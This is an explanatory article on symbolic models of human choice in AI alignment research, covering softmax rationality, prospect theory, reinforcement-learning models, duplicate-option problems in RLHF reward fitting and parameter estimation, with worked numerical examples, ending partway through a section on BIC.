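# Symbolic Models of Human Behaviour in AI Alignment Research

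## What a symbolic model of human behaviour is

A symbolic model of human behaviour is a short equation, rule or computer program that takes in what a person has seen and done so far and returns how likely that person is to take each available action. Psychologists and economists have built such models for decades. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, use them to infer what people value from their choices, to predict what people working with a machine will do, and to interpret the judgements that human raters give during training. These models appeal to researchers because they are readable. Each part represents a claim about how people decide, and anyone who doubts the claim can change that part without changing the rest.

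### The definition

Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, define the object in general form. Writing f for the model:

P(next action) = f(history; parameters)

The history is everything the person has observed, chosen and received up to the choice in question. The parameters are numbers that vary from person to person, such as how quickly somebody learns from a bad outcome, while f is the same for everyone the model covers. The output is a probability for each available action, and these sum to one.

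*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent form for people playing repeated rock-paper-scissors. Each round, the function takes the latest pair of moves, the reward and a stored internal state, and returns the probabilities for the next move and an updated state, so it does not have to process the whole history again.

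Before fitting a function of this form, Kwon and colleagues check that it is a legitimate model. The same history and parameters must always give the same probabilities, so the function cannot call a random number generator. The output probabilities already represent the randomness in the person's choices. The function also cannot use the choice it is supposed to predict or anything that happened later. To test for the use of later data, they corrupt the later entries and confirm that the prediction does not change. A program can easily break this condition by accident, for example by comparing each trial with the participant's average over the whole experiment, which includes trials the participant had not yet reached.

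### One commuter, written three ways

Suppose a commuter drives to work each morning by the motorway or by the river road. The history is a list of past mornings, with the road taken and the minutes spent. One hypothesis is that the commuter compares average times. With T for the average so far on each road:

P(motorway) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (T(river) − T(motorway))))

The single parameter β sets how strongly the commuter responds to a difference in minutes. If the motorway averages 30 minutes, the river road averages 35, and β is 0.2, the commuter takes the motorway with probability 0.73. At β = 0 that probability is 0.5, and at β = 1 the same five-minute difference raises it above 0.99.

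A second hypothesis does without averages. It is an if-then rule: if yesterday's drive took more than 40 minutes, take the other road today; otherwise take the same road again. As a program, with one addition, the rule looks like this:

```
function next_road(history; limit, epsilon):
    road, minutes = last entry in history
    if minutes > limit:
        predicted = the other road
    else:
        predicted = road
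    return {predicted: 1 - epsilon, not predicted: epsilon}
```

The two hypotheses make different predictions after an unusually slow drive. Suppose an accident yesterday made the motorway drive take 50 minutes, which raised the motorway average from 30 to 31. The equation still gives the motorway a probability of 0.69 this morning. The program, with the limit at 40 and epsilon at 0.1, gives it 0.1. A researcher would learn a good deal about which model is closer to this commuter from a few such mornings.

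The addition is epsilon (ε), the noise rule. Without it, the program assigns probability 1 to a single road. Researchers score a model by its likelihood, the probability it assigns to the choices the person actually made, which is the product of the probabilities for each morning. One morning on the unpredicted road, perhaps to buy petrol, makes the product zero, so a rule that fails once in a year scores no better than a rule that fails every day. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard fix, which gives the predicted action probability 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions. If the commuter's rule matches 18 mornings out of 20 and ε is 0.1, the likelihood is 0.9 to the power 18 times 0.1 squared, or about 0.0015. That is nearly 1,600 times the likelihood under a coin toss.

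The noise rule is also a claim about the person. If ε is split equally among the actions, a disastrous mistake is as likely as a trivial one, whereas in the equation above, worse mistakes are less likely.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) do not use a noise probability in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They search for programs that reproduce the wrong answers people give to visual puzzles, and keep a program only if its output matches the person's answer, allowing at most two mismatched cells on larger grids. This is enough to explain an answer already given, but the programs would also need a noise rule to predict the next answer with a probability.

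### What the term leaves out

A neural network trained on behaviour has the same inputs and outputs as f, and often predicts very well. Wang and colleagues include a recurrent network, which carries a memory from round to round, as a baseline for what a flexible learner can achieve. But its parameters are connection weights, and no single weight represents a claim about the player. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from decisions about who should receive a kidney. Some people consider only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. A neural network may learn to behave as if it had that threshold, but nobody could find the threshold by inspecting its weights.

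Wang and colleagues point out that hand-written equations and neural networks can both take the form of programs, so being a program does not make a model symbolic. They measure readability with Halstead effort, a software-engineering formula that uses the operators and operands in a piece of code to estimate how hard it is to understand. By that measure, being symbolic is a matter of degree, and a very long program full of unexplained constants would be little more readable than a network.

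A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text, can also imitate people directly. As a baseline, Jha and colleagues describe the situation to an LLM and ask it what the person will do next. Centaur is also trained on a large collection of human behavioural data. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a foundation model of human cognition. Neither the baseline LLM nor Centaur is a symbolic model. But LLMs can also write code, and if one writes the commuter program above, that program is still a symbolic model.

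Normative theories prescribe how people ought to choose, but they can take the same form as models that describe how people do choose. For rock-paper-scissors, game theory recommends playing each move a third of the time, because an opponent can exploit any pattern. This rule is a symbolic model with no parameters, and Wang and colleagues start their search for better programs from it. It is wrong as a description of people, who favour rock on the first move and whose later moves depend on whether they have just won or lost. Alignment researchers have not always kept the two purposes separate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes rational choice theory's descriptive claims from its normative ones, and observes that AI researchers who try to learn human preferences often take for granted that the theory describes people.

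### Reward function, planner, policy

The commuter's equation mixes a claim about what the commuter wants (less time on the road) with a claim about how the wanting turns into driving (compare averages, with some noise). Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the vocabulary for pulling these apart. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in situation s, and the number says how good that is for the person. A policy π(a | s) is a full description of behaviour, the probability of each action in each situation. The planner p connects them:

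π = p(R)

The planner describes how a person turns what they want into what they do, including the effects of skill, forgetfulness and bias. (For convenience, Armstrong and Mindermann use policies that pick one definite action per situation, but policies that give each action a probability are more useful for real people.) Where a person's beliefs may be wrong or incomplete, the planner also takes those beliefs as an input. For the commuter, the reward is minus the minutes spent driving, and the beliefs are the two averages.

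By far the most common planner in alignment work is the softmax rule, which also goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. If V(a) is the value the person expects from action a, then

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(β × V(b))

People choose better options more often, and this preference strengthens as the gap in value grows. With two roads and V equal to minus the average travel time in minutes, the formula reduces to the commuter's equation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the rule can be read as describing a person who perceives each option's definite but hidden utility with some noise. The survey adds that statisticians call the rule the multinomial logit model, or the Bradley–Terry model when the options come in pairs. Real choices depart from the rule in systematic ways, but it remains the default because it is simple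 and covers many kinds of choice.

### Three uses in alignment, and what each demands

The least demanding use of a symbolic model is predicting the people an AI system acts alongside. A car has to predict whether a pedestrian will step out, and a household robot has to predict which room its owner is about to tidy. Jha and colleagues argue that much of this behaviour follows scripts. A person at a crosswalk waits for the light and then crosses, and an observer can predict this without inferring where the person is going or why. A model for this purpose has to work from few observations, run fast, and stay accurate in new situations. It does not have to match how the person actually decides. If two programs give the same predictions wherever the robot will meet its owner, the robot can use either.

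In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of an AI system's outputs, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and train the system to score well on it. Fitting the reward function requires a model of the rater. As *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains, that model is normally the softmax rule with one fixed β, which represents how noisy the feedback is overall. Jeon, Milli and Dragan showed in 2020 that one can also model many other kinds of feedback as softmax choices, which lets a system learn from several kinds at once. This leaves open what β should be, which *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) examines. A robot that overestimates its teacher's rationality will treat clumsy demonstrations as what the teacher intended and infer the wrong reward.

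Raters also make systematic errors. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in training signals. These errors matter beyond the comparison stage, because Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgement at every stage of the training pipeline, from curating data to overseeing finished systems. To interpret feedback, a model must separate how good an output was from how good it looked to the rater. Simulating feedback is easier, because the simulated rater only has to make realistic mistakes. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) describes one such benchmark, B-Pref, whose artificial raters make systematic errors, skip some comparisons and give too much weight to what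 they saw last.

Inferring values from behaviour demands the most from a model. Copying the person is simpler, but Armstrong and Mindermann explain that an AI system that has only learned to imitate cannot outperform the person or carry the person's aims into a new environment, while a reward function offers a way to do both. To infer that reward function, the model has to divide the policy correctly into planner and reward, and good predictions do not guarantee that it has. If we reverse the sign of the reward in the commuter's equation, so that the commuter loves long drives, and also reverse the sign of β, so that the commuter reliably picks the worse option, every probability stays the same. This doesn't matter for a car that only needs to predict what the commuter will do, but a car that chooses the route for the commuter would look for traffic jams if it used the reversed reward.

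Something beyond the choices therefore has to rule out the second reading. *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, a short post on synthesising human preferences, says an AI system needs a human theory of mind, meaning people's sense of what others want and think. The post predicts that this will be so hard to spell out that researchers will have to build it in deliberately. A commenter replies that people also can't say how they recognise pictures of cats, yet general learning methods do better at that task than hand-coded solutions. This seems a fair objection to the claim about difficulty, but a weaker one to the case for explicit assumptions. A reply to the comment accepts that such methods might also work for theory of mind, given the right training data, but adds that they would not settle preferences that are themselves underdefined.

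### From production rules to programs written by LLMs

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) traces the idea of describing thought in symbols to George Boole in 1854. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were the first to write programs as models of particular people. From the 1950s on, they wrote programs that solved problems roughly as people do. For *Human Problem Solving* (1972), they asked people to think aloud while solving puzzles, then wrote sets of production rules to match the transcripts step by step. A production rule pairs a condition with an action, like the commuter's if-then rule. Later researchers explained children's arithmetic mistakes the same way, as bugs in a correct procedure. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will get many subtractions wrong in predictable ways.

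Alongside the rules, researchers developed equations with parameters that they fit to each person's choices. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho's 1999 model combined learning from rewards with beliefs about what opponents would do. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a model that mixes habit with planning, and psychologists still use it as a benchmark. Experts built all of these models by hand, which LeGris and colleagues name as the main historical obstacle to symbolic modelling. They consider it tolerable in small laboratory tasks, where one can more or less list the possible strategies, but a serious difficulty in open-ended ones. Jagadish and colleagues note that this work can take years from first hypothesis to publication, and that researchers tend to try only the kinds of model they already know.

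From the early 1990s, genetic programming, which breeds formulas by random variation and selection, offered a way to automate the work, but it scaled badly and had trouble using prior knowledge. LLMs that write code supplied that knowledge. In 2025 two systems, CogFunSearch and GeCCo, used LLMs to propose cognitive models as programs and improve them based on how well they fitted people's choices. The same year, Jha and colleagues used LLM-written programs to predict actions. By 2026, Kwon and colleagues' method could generate and test 200 candidate models in a single run.

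LeGris and colleagues present their system as an automated version of what Newell and Simon did with individual transcripts. But they have only finished answers, not transcripts, so their programs show a rule that would produce a person's answer, not how the person reached it.

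## Equations for choosing and for learning from reward

The oldest equations for human choice describe a person who chooses once between options with known outcomes and odds. Newer equations describe a person who chooses repeatedly and must learn by trial what reward each option gives. Both kinds assign a value to each option and then usually use the softmax rule to turn the values into probabilities.

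### Gambles and delays

Expected utility theory gives an option the value

EU(option) = sum over outcomes x of p(x) × U(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the outcome and U(x), its utility, is how much the outcome is worth to the person. For money, U usually flattens out, so that a second £50 adds less than the first. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some such U. Real people break these conditions in regular ways. They mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and they misjudge very high and very low probabilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers prospect theory a better model of both habits.

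Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and gave it its usual form in 1992. People in this theory value changes from where they stand now, and they give each probability a weight that differs from its true size:

v(gain of x) = x^a

v(loss of x) = −λ × x^a

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The exponent a makes the value function flatten as gains and losses grow, λ sets the strength of loss aversion, and γ controls how the weights people give to outcomes differ from the actual probabilities. For the typical participant in the 1992 experiments, a was about 0.88, λ was about 2.25 and, for gains, γ was about 0.61. With these values, a gain must be about £251 to offset a loss of £100. A 1% chance of winning gets a weight of 0.055 and a 99% chance a weight of only 0.91, which helps explain why people buy lottery tickets and pay extra for certainty.

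Now offer this person £45 for sure or a 50% chance of £100. The sure sum is worth 45^0.88, or 28.5. The £100 is worth 57.5, but the 50% chance gets a weight of 0.42, so the gamble is worth 24.2. With β at 0.2, the softmax rule gives the sure sum a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × 4.3)), which is about 0.70, even though the gamble pays £50 on average. Switching the parts of the theory on one at a time, with the same β, shows how much each contributes:

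| Assumption | Value of £45 | Value of the gamble | P(takes the £45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at face value, true odds | 45 | 50 | 0.27 |
| Flattened value, true odds | 28.5 | 28.8 | 0.49 |
| Flattened value, weighted odds | 28.5 | 24.2 | 0.70 |

Plain expected utility can also give 0.70 here, with an exponent of 0.7, a β of 0.48 and no probability weighting. Nobody could tell from this gamble alone whether the person gets less out of extra money or underrates an even chance. The difference matters for a system that chooses on the person's behalf, because its designers might want it to respect the first and correct the second. The two models give very different values for a long shot. A 1% chance of £100 is worth about £3.70 to the prospect-theory chooser and about 14 pence to the expected-utility chooser, so researchers fit these models to many gambles with varied odds.

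Delay lowers value as well. Economists' standard formula multiplies an amount by the same factor for every day of waiting. Hyperbolic discounting divides the amount A by a number that grows with the delay D:

V = A / (1 + k × D)

If k is 0.01 per day, £60 in 30 days is worth £46.15 now, so the person takes £50 today with probability 0.68 (again with β at 0.2). If both payments are delayed by a year, the £50 is worth £10.75 and the £60 is worth £12.12, so the person takes the £50 with probability 0.43. With a constant daily factor, the extra year would shrink both values by the same proportion, and the person's preference would never reverse. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) note in *CogBench*, a set of psychology experiments adapted for language models, that people generally prefer immediate gains but that researchers still disagree about the exact shape of the discount curve.

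### Learning what each option pays

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get a list of odds. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989 as a method for machines, describes how somebody could manage without one. The learner keeps a value Q for each option and corrects it after each try:

Q(chosen) ← Q(chosen) + α × (r − Q(chosen))

Here r is the reward, r minus Q is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. When one choice leads to another, the full rule adds the value of the best next action to r. If an option has a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.3, a reward of 1 raises the value to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.65. If the next try brings no reward, the value falls to 0.455. At this learning rate, the latest reward has a weight of 0.3 in the current value, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147, so choosing a learning rate also means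 assuming how far back a person's experience affects the current value.

Psychologists have added several terms to this equation. One common change is to use separate learning rates for outcomes that are better than expected and outcomes that are worse. Coda-Forno and colleagues say that people typically learn faster from the better ones, and call this an optimism bias. Suppose an option pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the learner uses a rate of 0.3 for better outcomes and 0.1 for worse ones. The value stops drifting where the average push up, 0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − Q), equals the average push down, 0.5 × 0.1 × Q. That happens at 0.75, so this person permanently overrates the option by half. Kwon and colleagues use a model with two learning rates as the standard for one of their tasks, in which 386 people chose among three options. One option paid off 80% of the time and the others 20%,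 and the good option changed every 15 trials, so someone who learns slowly from worse outcomes will stay too long with the previous good option.

The model can also include forgetting. After each trial, it multiplies the value of every option the person did not choose by, say, 0.9. A third term, the bonus κ, represents the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its reward. The modeller adds κ to the value of the last option chosen before applying the softmax rule. If the last choice has a value of 0.65, the alternative has a value of 0.5, and β is 3, the person repeats the choice with probability 0.61 without the bonus and 0.74 with a κ of 0.2.

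These terms affect what an observer concludes about the person's values. Without κ, the model gives a probability of 0.74 only if the gap in value is 0.35 instead of 0.15, so an observer using it will mistake a habit of repeating choices for a strong preference. Forgetting also favours the last choice, because only the values of the other options shrink. Either term can therefore partly reproduce the other's effect, and a short record of choices may not be enough to separate them.

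### Habit and planning in the two-step task

All the learners so far only repeat actions that have been rewarded. People can also work out where an action leads. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that separates these two ways of choosing. Each trial has two choices. In the version that *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* describes, the player first picks left or right. Left leads to a pink screen with a probability of about 0.7 and otherwise to a blue one, while right usually leads to the blue one. On each screen the player picks one of two further options, which may or may not give a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

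Trials with an unlikely outcome help distinguish habit from planning. Suppose a player picks left, unexpectedly lands on blue, and wins. A habitual player picks left again because left was followed by a reward, while a planner picks right because right usually leads to blue. After a win on the likely screen, both would repeat their first choice. Researchers can therefore compare how often people repeat the first choice after each kind of trial, as *Active inference and the two-step task* explains. Daw and colleagues found both influences in people's choices and in brain scans of the ventral striatum, a region whose learning signal researchers had associated with pure habit. The mixture of the two in that region matched the mixture that best explained the players' choices.

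The model built on this result simply averages the two kinds of value. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives the equations. For each first-stage action,

Q(action) = w × Q_plan(action) + (1 − w) × Q_habit(action)

Q_plan(action) = sum over screens of P(screen | action) × (best Q on that screen)

The update rule for Q_habit is a relative of Q-learning that *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* identifies as SARSA(λ). The parameter λ sets how much of the surprise at the end of the trial carries back to the first choice.

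If every value starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.3 and λ is 1, the win on the lucky trial raises the value of the chosen option on the blue screen to 0.65. It also raises the habit value of left to 0.65 and leaves that of right at 0.5. The planning value of left is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.545, and that of right is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.605. With w at 0.5, the combined value is 0.5975 for left and 0.5525 for right. Right has the higher combined value only when w exceeds about 0.71. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* fits a version with seven parameters per person: w, λ, a term for repeating choices, and a learning rate and a β for each of the two stages.

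A low w in the original task may just mean that the player saw no point in planning, rather than that they were bad at it. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that this task gave players little incentive to plan, and that a newer version rewards planning more. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* discusses how small changes to the task also alter what habit and planning each predict. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers a rival account, in which a player who appears to follow habit is running through a learned sequence of actions.

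The mixture also describes the choices incompletely. Kwon and colleagues compared models on two-step data from 548 people, scoring them on participants held out of the search. They used BIC, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, so lower scores are better. A simplified hybrid of planning and habit scored 255.2, slightly better than the 257.9 for habit alone, while equations from their automated search averaged about 221. Adding planning to habit therefore improved the score far less than the changes the search found.

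### Red bus, blue bus

The learning equations and the gamble equations have the softmax rule in common. It descends from work by the psychologists R. Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard in the late 1950s, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces its use in RLHF to the same source. One consequence of the rule is easy to miss. Divide the probability of one option by that of another and the sum at the bottom cancels:

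P(x) / P(y) = exp(β × (V(x) − V(y)))

Nothing about any other option is left in the formula. Theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

Suppose a commuter likes the car and the red bus equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue and lists them as a separate service. The softmax rule now assigns each of the three equally good options a probability of one third, so the car drops from 0.5 to 0.33 even though only the buses' paint and listing have changed. A sensible prediction would leave the car at 0.5 and give each bus 0.25.

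The softmax rule can also mislead an observer who infers preferences from choices. If the commuter takes the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time, an observer who assumes the rule has to conclude that the commuter values the car more. With β at 0.2 per minute, as in the driving example, the car seems to be worth an extra three and a half minutes of travel, even though the commuter has no such preference.

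*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to an assumption of independence. One can derive the softmax rule from a person who always picks the best option, if each option's value includes a random amount that varies from person to person or from day to day. The derivation requires this amount to be drawn independently for each option, from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Two buses of different colours therefore get two chances to be the best option. In reality, whatever makes the bus attractive on a given morning, such as rain or a sore knee, applies to both.

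### Decoys

A second case is harder for the softmax rule, because adding an option shifts people's choices in a direction the rule does not allow. Suppose half of a group of tenants choose a flat at £900 a month with a 20-minute commute, and half choose one at £700 with a 40-minute commute. The letting agent then adds a third flat at £950 with a 25-minute commute, which hardly anyone wants because it is worse than the first in both respects. The share choosing the £900 flat goes up. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this decoy effect in 1982. Experimenters have reproduced it more reliably with options laid out as tables of numbers than with pictures or real goods.

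Under the softmax rule, every new option adds a positive term to the denominator, so the probability of each existing option falls. A very bad decoy lowers it only slightly, but no choice of values or β can make a decoy raise it. A modeller can produce a rise by letting the value of the £900 flat depend on which other flats are on the list. Then either there is no single reward function for an AI system to learn, or the comparison between flats belongs in the planner, as a bias.

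### LESS

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) worked out a fix for the duplicate problem in robotics, where duplicates are common. When a person guides a robot's arm through a movement, the robot treats that movement as a choice among all the paths the arm could have taken. In a continuous space almost every path has countless near-copies, and some regions hold many more of them than others.

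They started from an existing idea, the attribute rule. On this rule a person first chooses an attribute, such as being a bus, and then chooses among the options that have it. This handles exact duplicates. Paths differ by degrees, so Bobu and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no attribute with a measure of similarity:

P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / (total similarity of the path to all paths, including itself)

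R is the reward. Similarity depends on the paths' features, which are measurable properties such as distance from an obstacle, and it falls along a bell curve as the difference between features grows. An automatic procedure sets the curve's width. In the bus example, the car is similar only to itself, so its total is 1, while each bus has a total of 2. The weights are therefore 1, ½ and ½, which give the sensible probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the buses were only half similar, each would have a total of 1.5, and the car's probability would be 0.43.

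Bobu and colleagues tested the formula on people choosing a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw a route on the left and an equally short one on the right, and 47.5% of them went left. Another group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right. The softmax rule predicts that the left share drops to 23%, while LESS predicts that it stays at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, with 37 people in the second group, the test could easily have missed a moderate error in the LESS prediction. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

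What a robot learns from a demonstration also depends on which of the two models it uses. With the softmax rule, it learns too much from a path in an empty region and too little from one in a crowded region, where the many good alternatives in the rule's sum make the demonstrated path look like a weak signal. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations per model, inference was better when the robot assumed the model that had generated the demonstrations, whether that was softmax or LESS. The case for LESS therefore depends on people actually choosing the way it describes.

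Twelve people moved a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, keeping it near the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. Because a robot can't list every possible path, it has to compare the demonstration with a sample of paths. Bobu and colleagues measured how much the inferred reward changed from one sample to another. On the laptop task, when the robot learned from one demonstration at a time, LESS gave steadier results than the ordinary softmax rule with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but the difference disappeared with 300 or more. When the robot learned from all 12 people at once, softmax was steadier. The experiment could measure only the steadiness of the inferred rewards, not their accuracy, because nobody knew the participants' true reward functions.

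LESS does not account for the effect of decoys. Its formula should even make the predictions worse, because the decoy flat resembles the £900 flat and so lowers that flat's weight, while real tenants move towards it. LESS also needs to know which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will, even if it adjusts for similarity, infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

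### Duplicates among the answers people rate

More recent work on duplicates is mostly about RLHF, where the options are answers from an AI system and many of them say the same thing in different words. Xu and colleagues describe a population in which 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another. If these people choose among two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the majority splits evenly, so each popular answer gets 30% of the choices and the unpopular answer gets 40%. A reward function fitted with the softmax rule then scores the unpopular answer higher than either popular one, by ln(4/3) or about 0.29, because adding a second popular answer divided the majority's choices.

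They found the same thing in a trained reward model. Asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, GPT-3.5 gave shorter answers and GPT-4 gave fuller ones. Raters simulated by GPT-4 preferred the GPT-4 answers about 70% of the time. With one answer from each system per comparison, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests, which is about the best possible when raters split that way. With one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it fell below 50%. The direction of the drop follows from the arithmetic, but its size means little because the experiment used one question, a small reward model, and simulated raters.

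Most RLHF compares answers in pairs, which avoids the vote-splitting. But *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that near-duplicate answers distort pairwise rankings in another way. When raters disagree, the standard fitting method ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the data. If answer A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 75%, then A averages 60% and B averages 57.5%, so A ranks first. Adding a reworded copy of C leaves A's average at 60% but raises B's to about 63%, so B now ranks first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

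Their remedy resembles LESS. The fitting procedure gives less weight to an answer that has many near-copies in the data and more weight to an unusual one. They prove that with these weights a near-duplicate can't change the learned reward much, and in a small test with answers and raters simulated by LLMs, duplicates moved the standard reward function significantly more than the weighted one. As with LESS, the quality of the correction is limited by the quality of the similarity measure, such as the distance between two answers' numerical representations in a language model.

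Others borrow more directly from voting theory. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a system trained by RLHF on two options almost always gave the one that the majority preferred. When a third option was added, it almost always gave the other of the original two. A maximal lottery is a voting rule that picks at random, using odds that no other set of odds would beat in a majority vote. It picked the majority's choice both times. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that reweighting the usual softmax fit can also make it respect majority preferences, and studied how it handles duplicates.

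Procaccia and colleagues also prove a limit that applies even without duplicates. With just two raters and two answers, no algorithm can always recover the raters' average reward from their pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Suppose β is 1, one rater values answer A above B by 10, and the other values B above A by 1. The first picks A almost every time and the second picks it 27% of the time, so A wins about 63% of comparisons. If the first rater's gap were 100, A would still win about 63%, because that rater was already picking A almost every time, but the average gap in reward would rise from 4.5 to 49.5.

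## Fitting a model to choices and testing it

An equation like Q-learning describes a different possible person for each combination of learning rate and β. To fit it, a researcher looks for the combination that best matches the choices of one person or group. The researcher must then test whether a rival equation does better, and whether the fitted numbers describe anything real about the person. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) is a practical guide to these steps for psychologists.

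### The likelihood of a sequence

As in the commuter example, the likelihood multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each actual choice. Written out with the history, it is

L = P(choice 1) × P(choice 2 | history so far) × ... × P(choice n | history so far)

Suppose someone plays two slot machines, A and B, whose values both start at 0.5. The player chooses A and wins 1, chooses A again and gets nothing, then chooses B. With a learning rate of 0.3, A's value moves to 0.65 and then 0.455, as in the earlier Q-learning example. With a β of 3, the three choices have probabilities 0.5, 0.61 and 0.53, and the likelihood, which is their product, is about 0.163. With a learning rate of 0.9 and the same β, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.79 and 0.77, and the likelihood is 0.306.

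Maximum likelihood fitting finds the parameter values that maximize this product. Three choices are far too few for this method. If β has no upper limit, the likelihood approaches 0.5 as β grows for every learning rate above zero, so we cannot infer from these choices how fast the player learns.

In practice, researchers add log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, because a product of 1,500 probabilities of 0.5 is so small that ordinary software rounds it to zero. The best parameters are the same either way. Logarithms also make the effect of one odd choice easy to see. A choice with probability 0.01 lowers the log-likelihood by 4.6, as much as nine choices with probability 0.60 combined. A few careless key presses can therefore greatly lower the estimate of β, unless the model includes a small lapse rate, similar to the ε in the commuter program.

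### Searching for the maximum

A researcher can fit a model with one or two parameters by trying a grid of values. At 100 values per parameter, two parameters need 10,000 evaluations, but the seven-parameter version of the two-step model would need 100 trillion. Researchers therefore normally use an optimiser, which starts from a guess and keeps moving to nearby values that raise the likelihood.

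An optimiser stops when no nearby parameter values fit better, even if much better ones lie further off. Wilson and Collins give the example of a model that combines reward learning with working memory. Its likelihood has several peaks, and the starting guess determines which one the optimiser reaches. They recommend repeating the search from random starting points until extra starts no longer improve the best result. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025), which introduced GeCCo, uses 20 starting points for each candidate model. *Likelihood-based Parameter Estimation and Comparison of Dynamical Cognitive Models* (2016) instead runs a genetic algorithm over the whole range of parameter values and then refines the result with a local search.

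Researchers also have to keep parameters within a sensible range, because a negative learning rate, for example, is hard to interpret. Nunes and Rudiuk (2018), in *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, compared hard limits with smooth constraints on simulated learning data and found evidence against using hard limits. Kwon and colleagues still use hard limits, which an LLM writes for each candidate model. An estimate exactly on a limit is often a sign that the range is wrong or the model lacks something.

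### Fitting one person or many

Fitting a model to each person separately works well when each person has a long record of choices. It assumes nothing about how people resemble one another, so an unusual person can get unusual parameters. But with short records, many extreme estimates are due to chance. According to van Geen and Gerraty, learning models often have parameters that cannot be estimated reliably from the data, which can make the models poor at predicting new choices.

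A hierarchical model fits everyone together. It assumes that each person's parameter θ comes from a bell curve that describes the group:

θ(person i) ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The fit estimates the group's mean μ and spread σ along with every person's θ. Suppose learning rates in the group average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one person's 20 choices alone give an estimate of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.2. Weighting the group average and the person's own estimate by their precision (one over the variance) gives a combined estimate of 0.38. With 500 choices, the standard error would be about 0.04 and the combined estimate would be 0.64. The group average strongly affects the estimate when a person has made few choices, and its effect becomes very small as the number of choices grows.

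Researchers who already have a good idea of the group's curve can fix it in advance and find each person's most probable parameters given that curve, which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. Wilson and Collins note that this can be more accurate than maximum likelihood, but that a badly chosen curve causes problems. A hierarchical model can have a similar problem. If patients and healthy volunteers share one curve, the fit pulls the two groups' estimates towards each other and hides some of the difference researchers are looking for, so it is better to give each group its own mean.

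An AI assistant with a new user has little data to work with, like a researcher with only 20 choices. A hierarchical model gives the assistant a reasonable first guess, but it treats an unusual user as more typical than they are until the assistant has seen enough of their choices.

### BIC and its penalty

A model with more parameters almost always fits the data better, because it can bend to match accidents. In an extreme case from Wilson and Collins, a model has one parameter per choice, equal to the choice the person made. It fits perfectly and predicts nothing. The Bayesian Information Criterion corrects for this by charging for each parameter:

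BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

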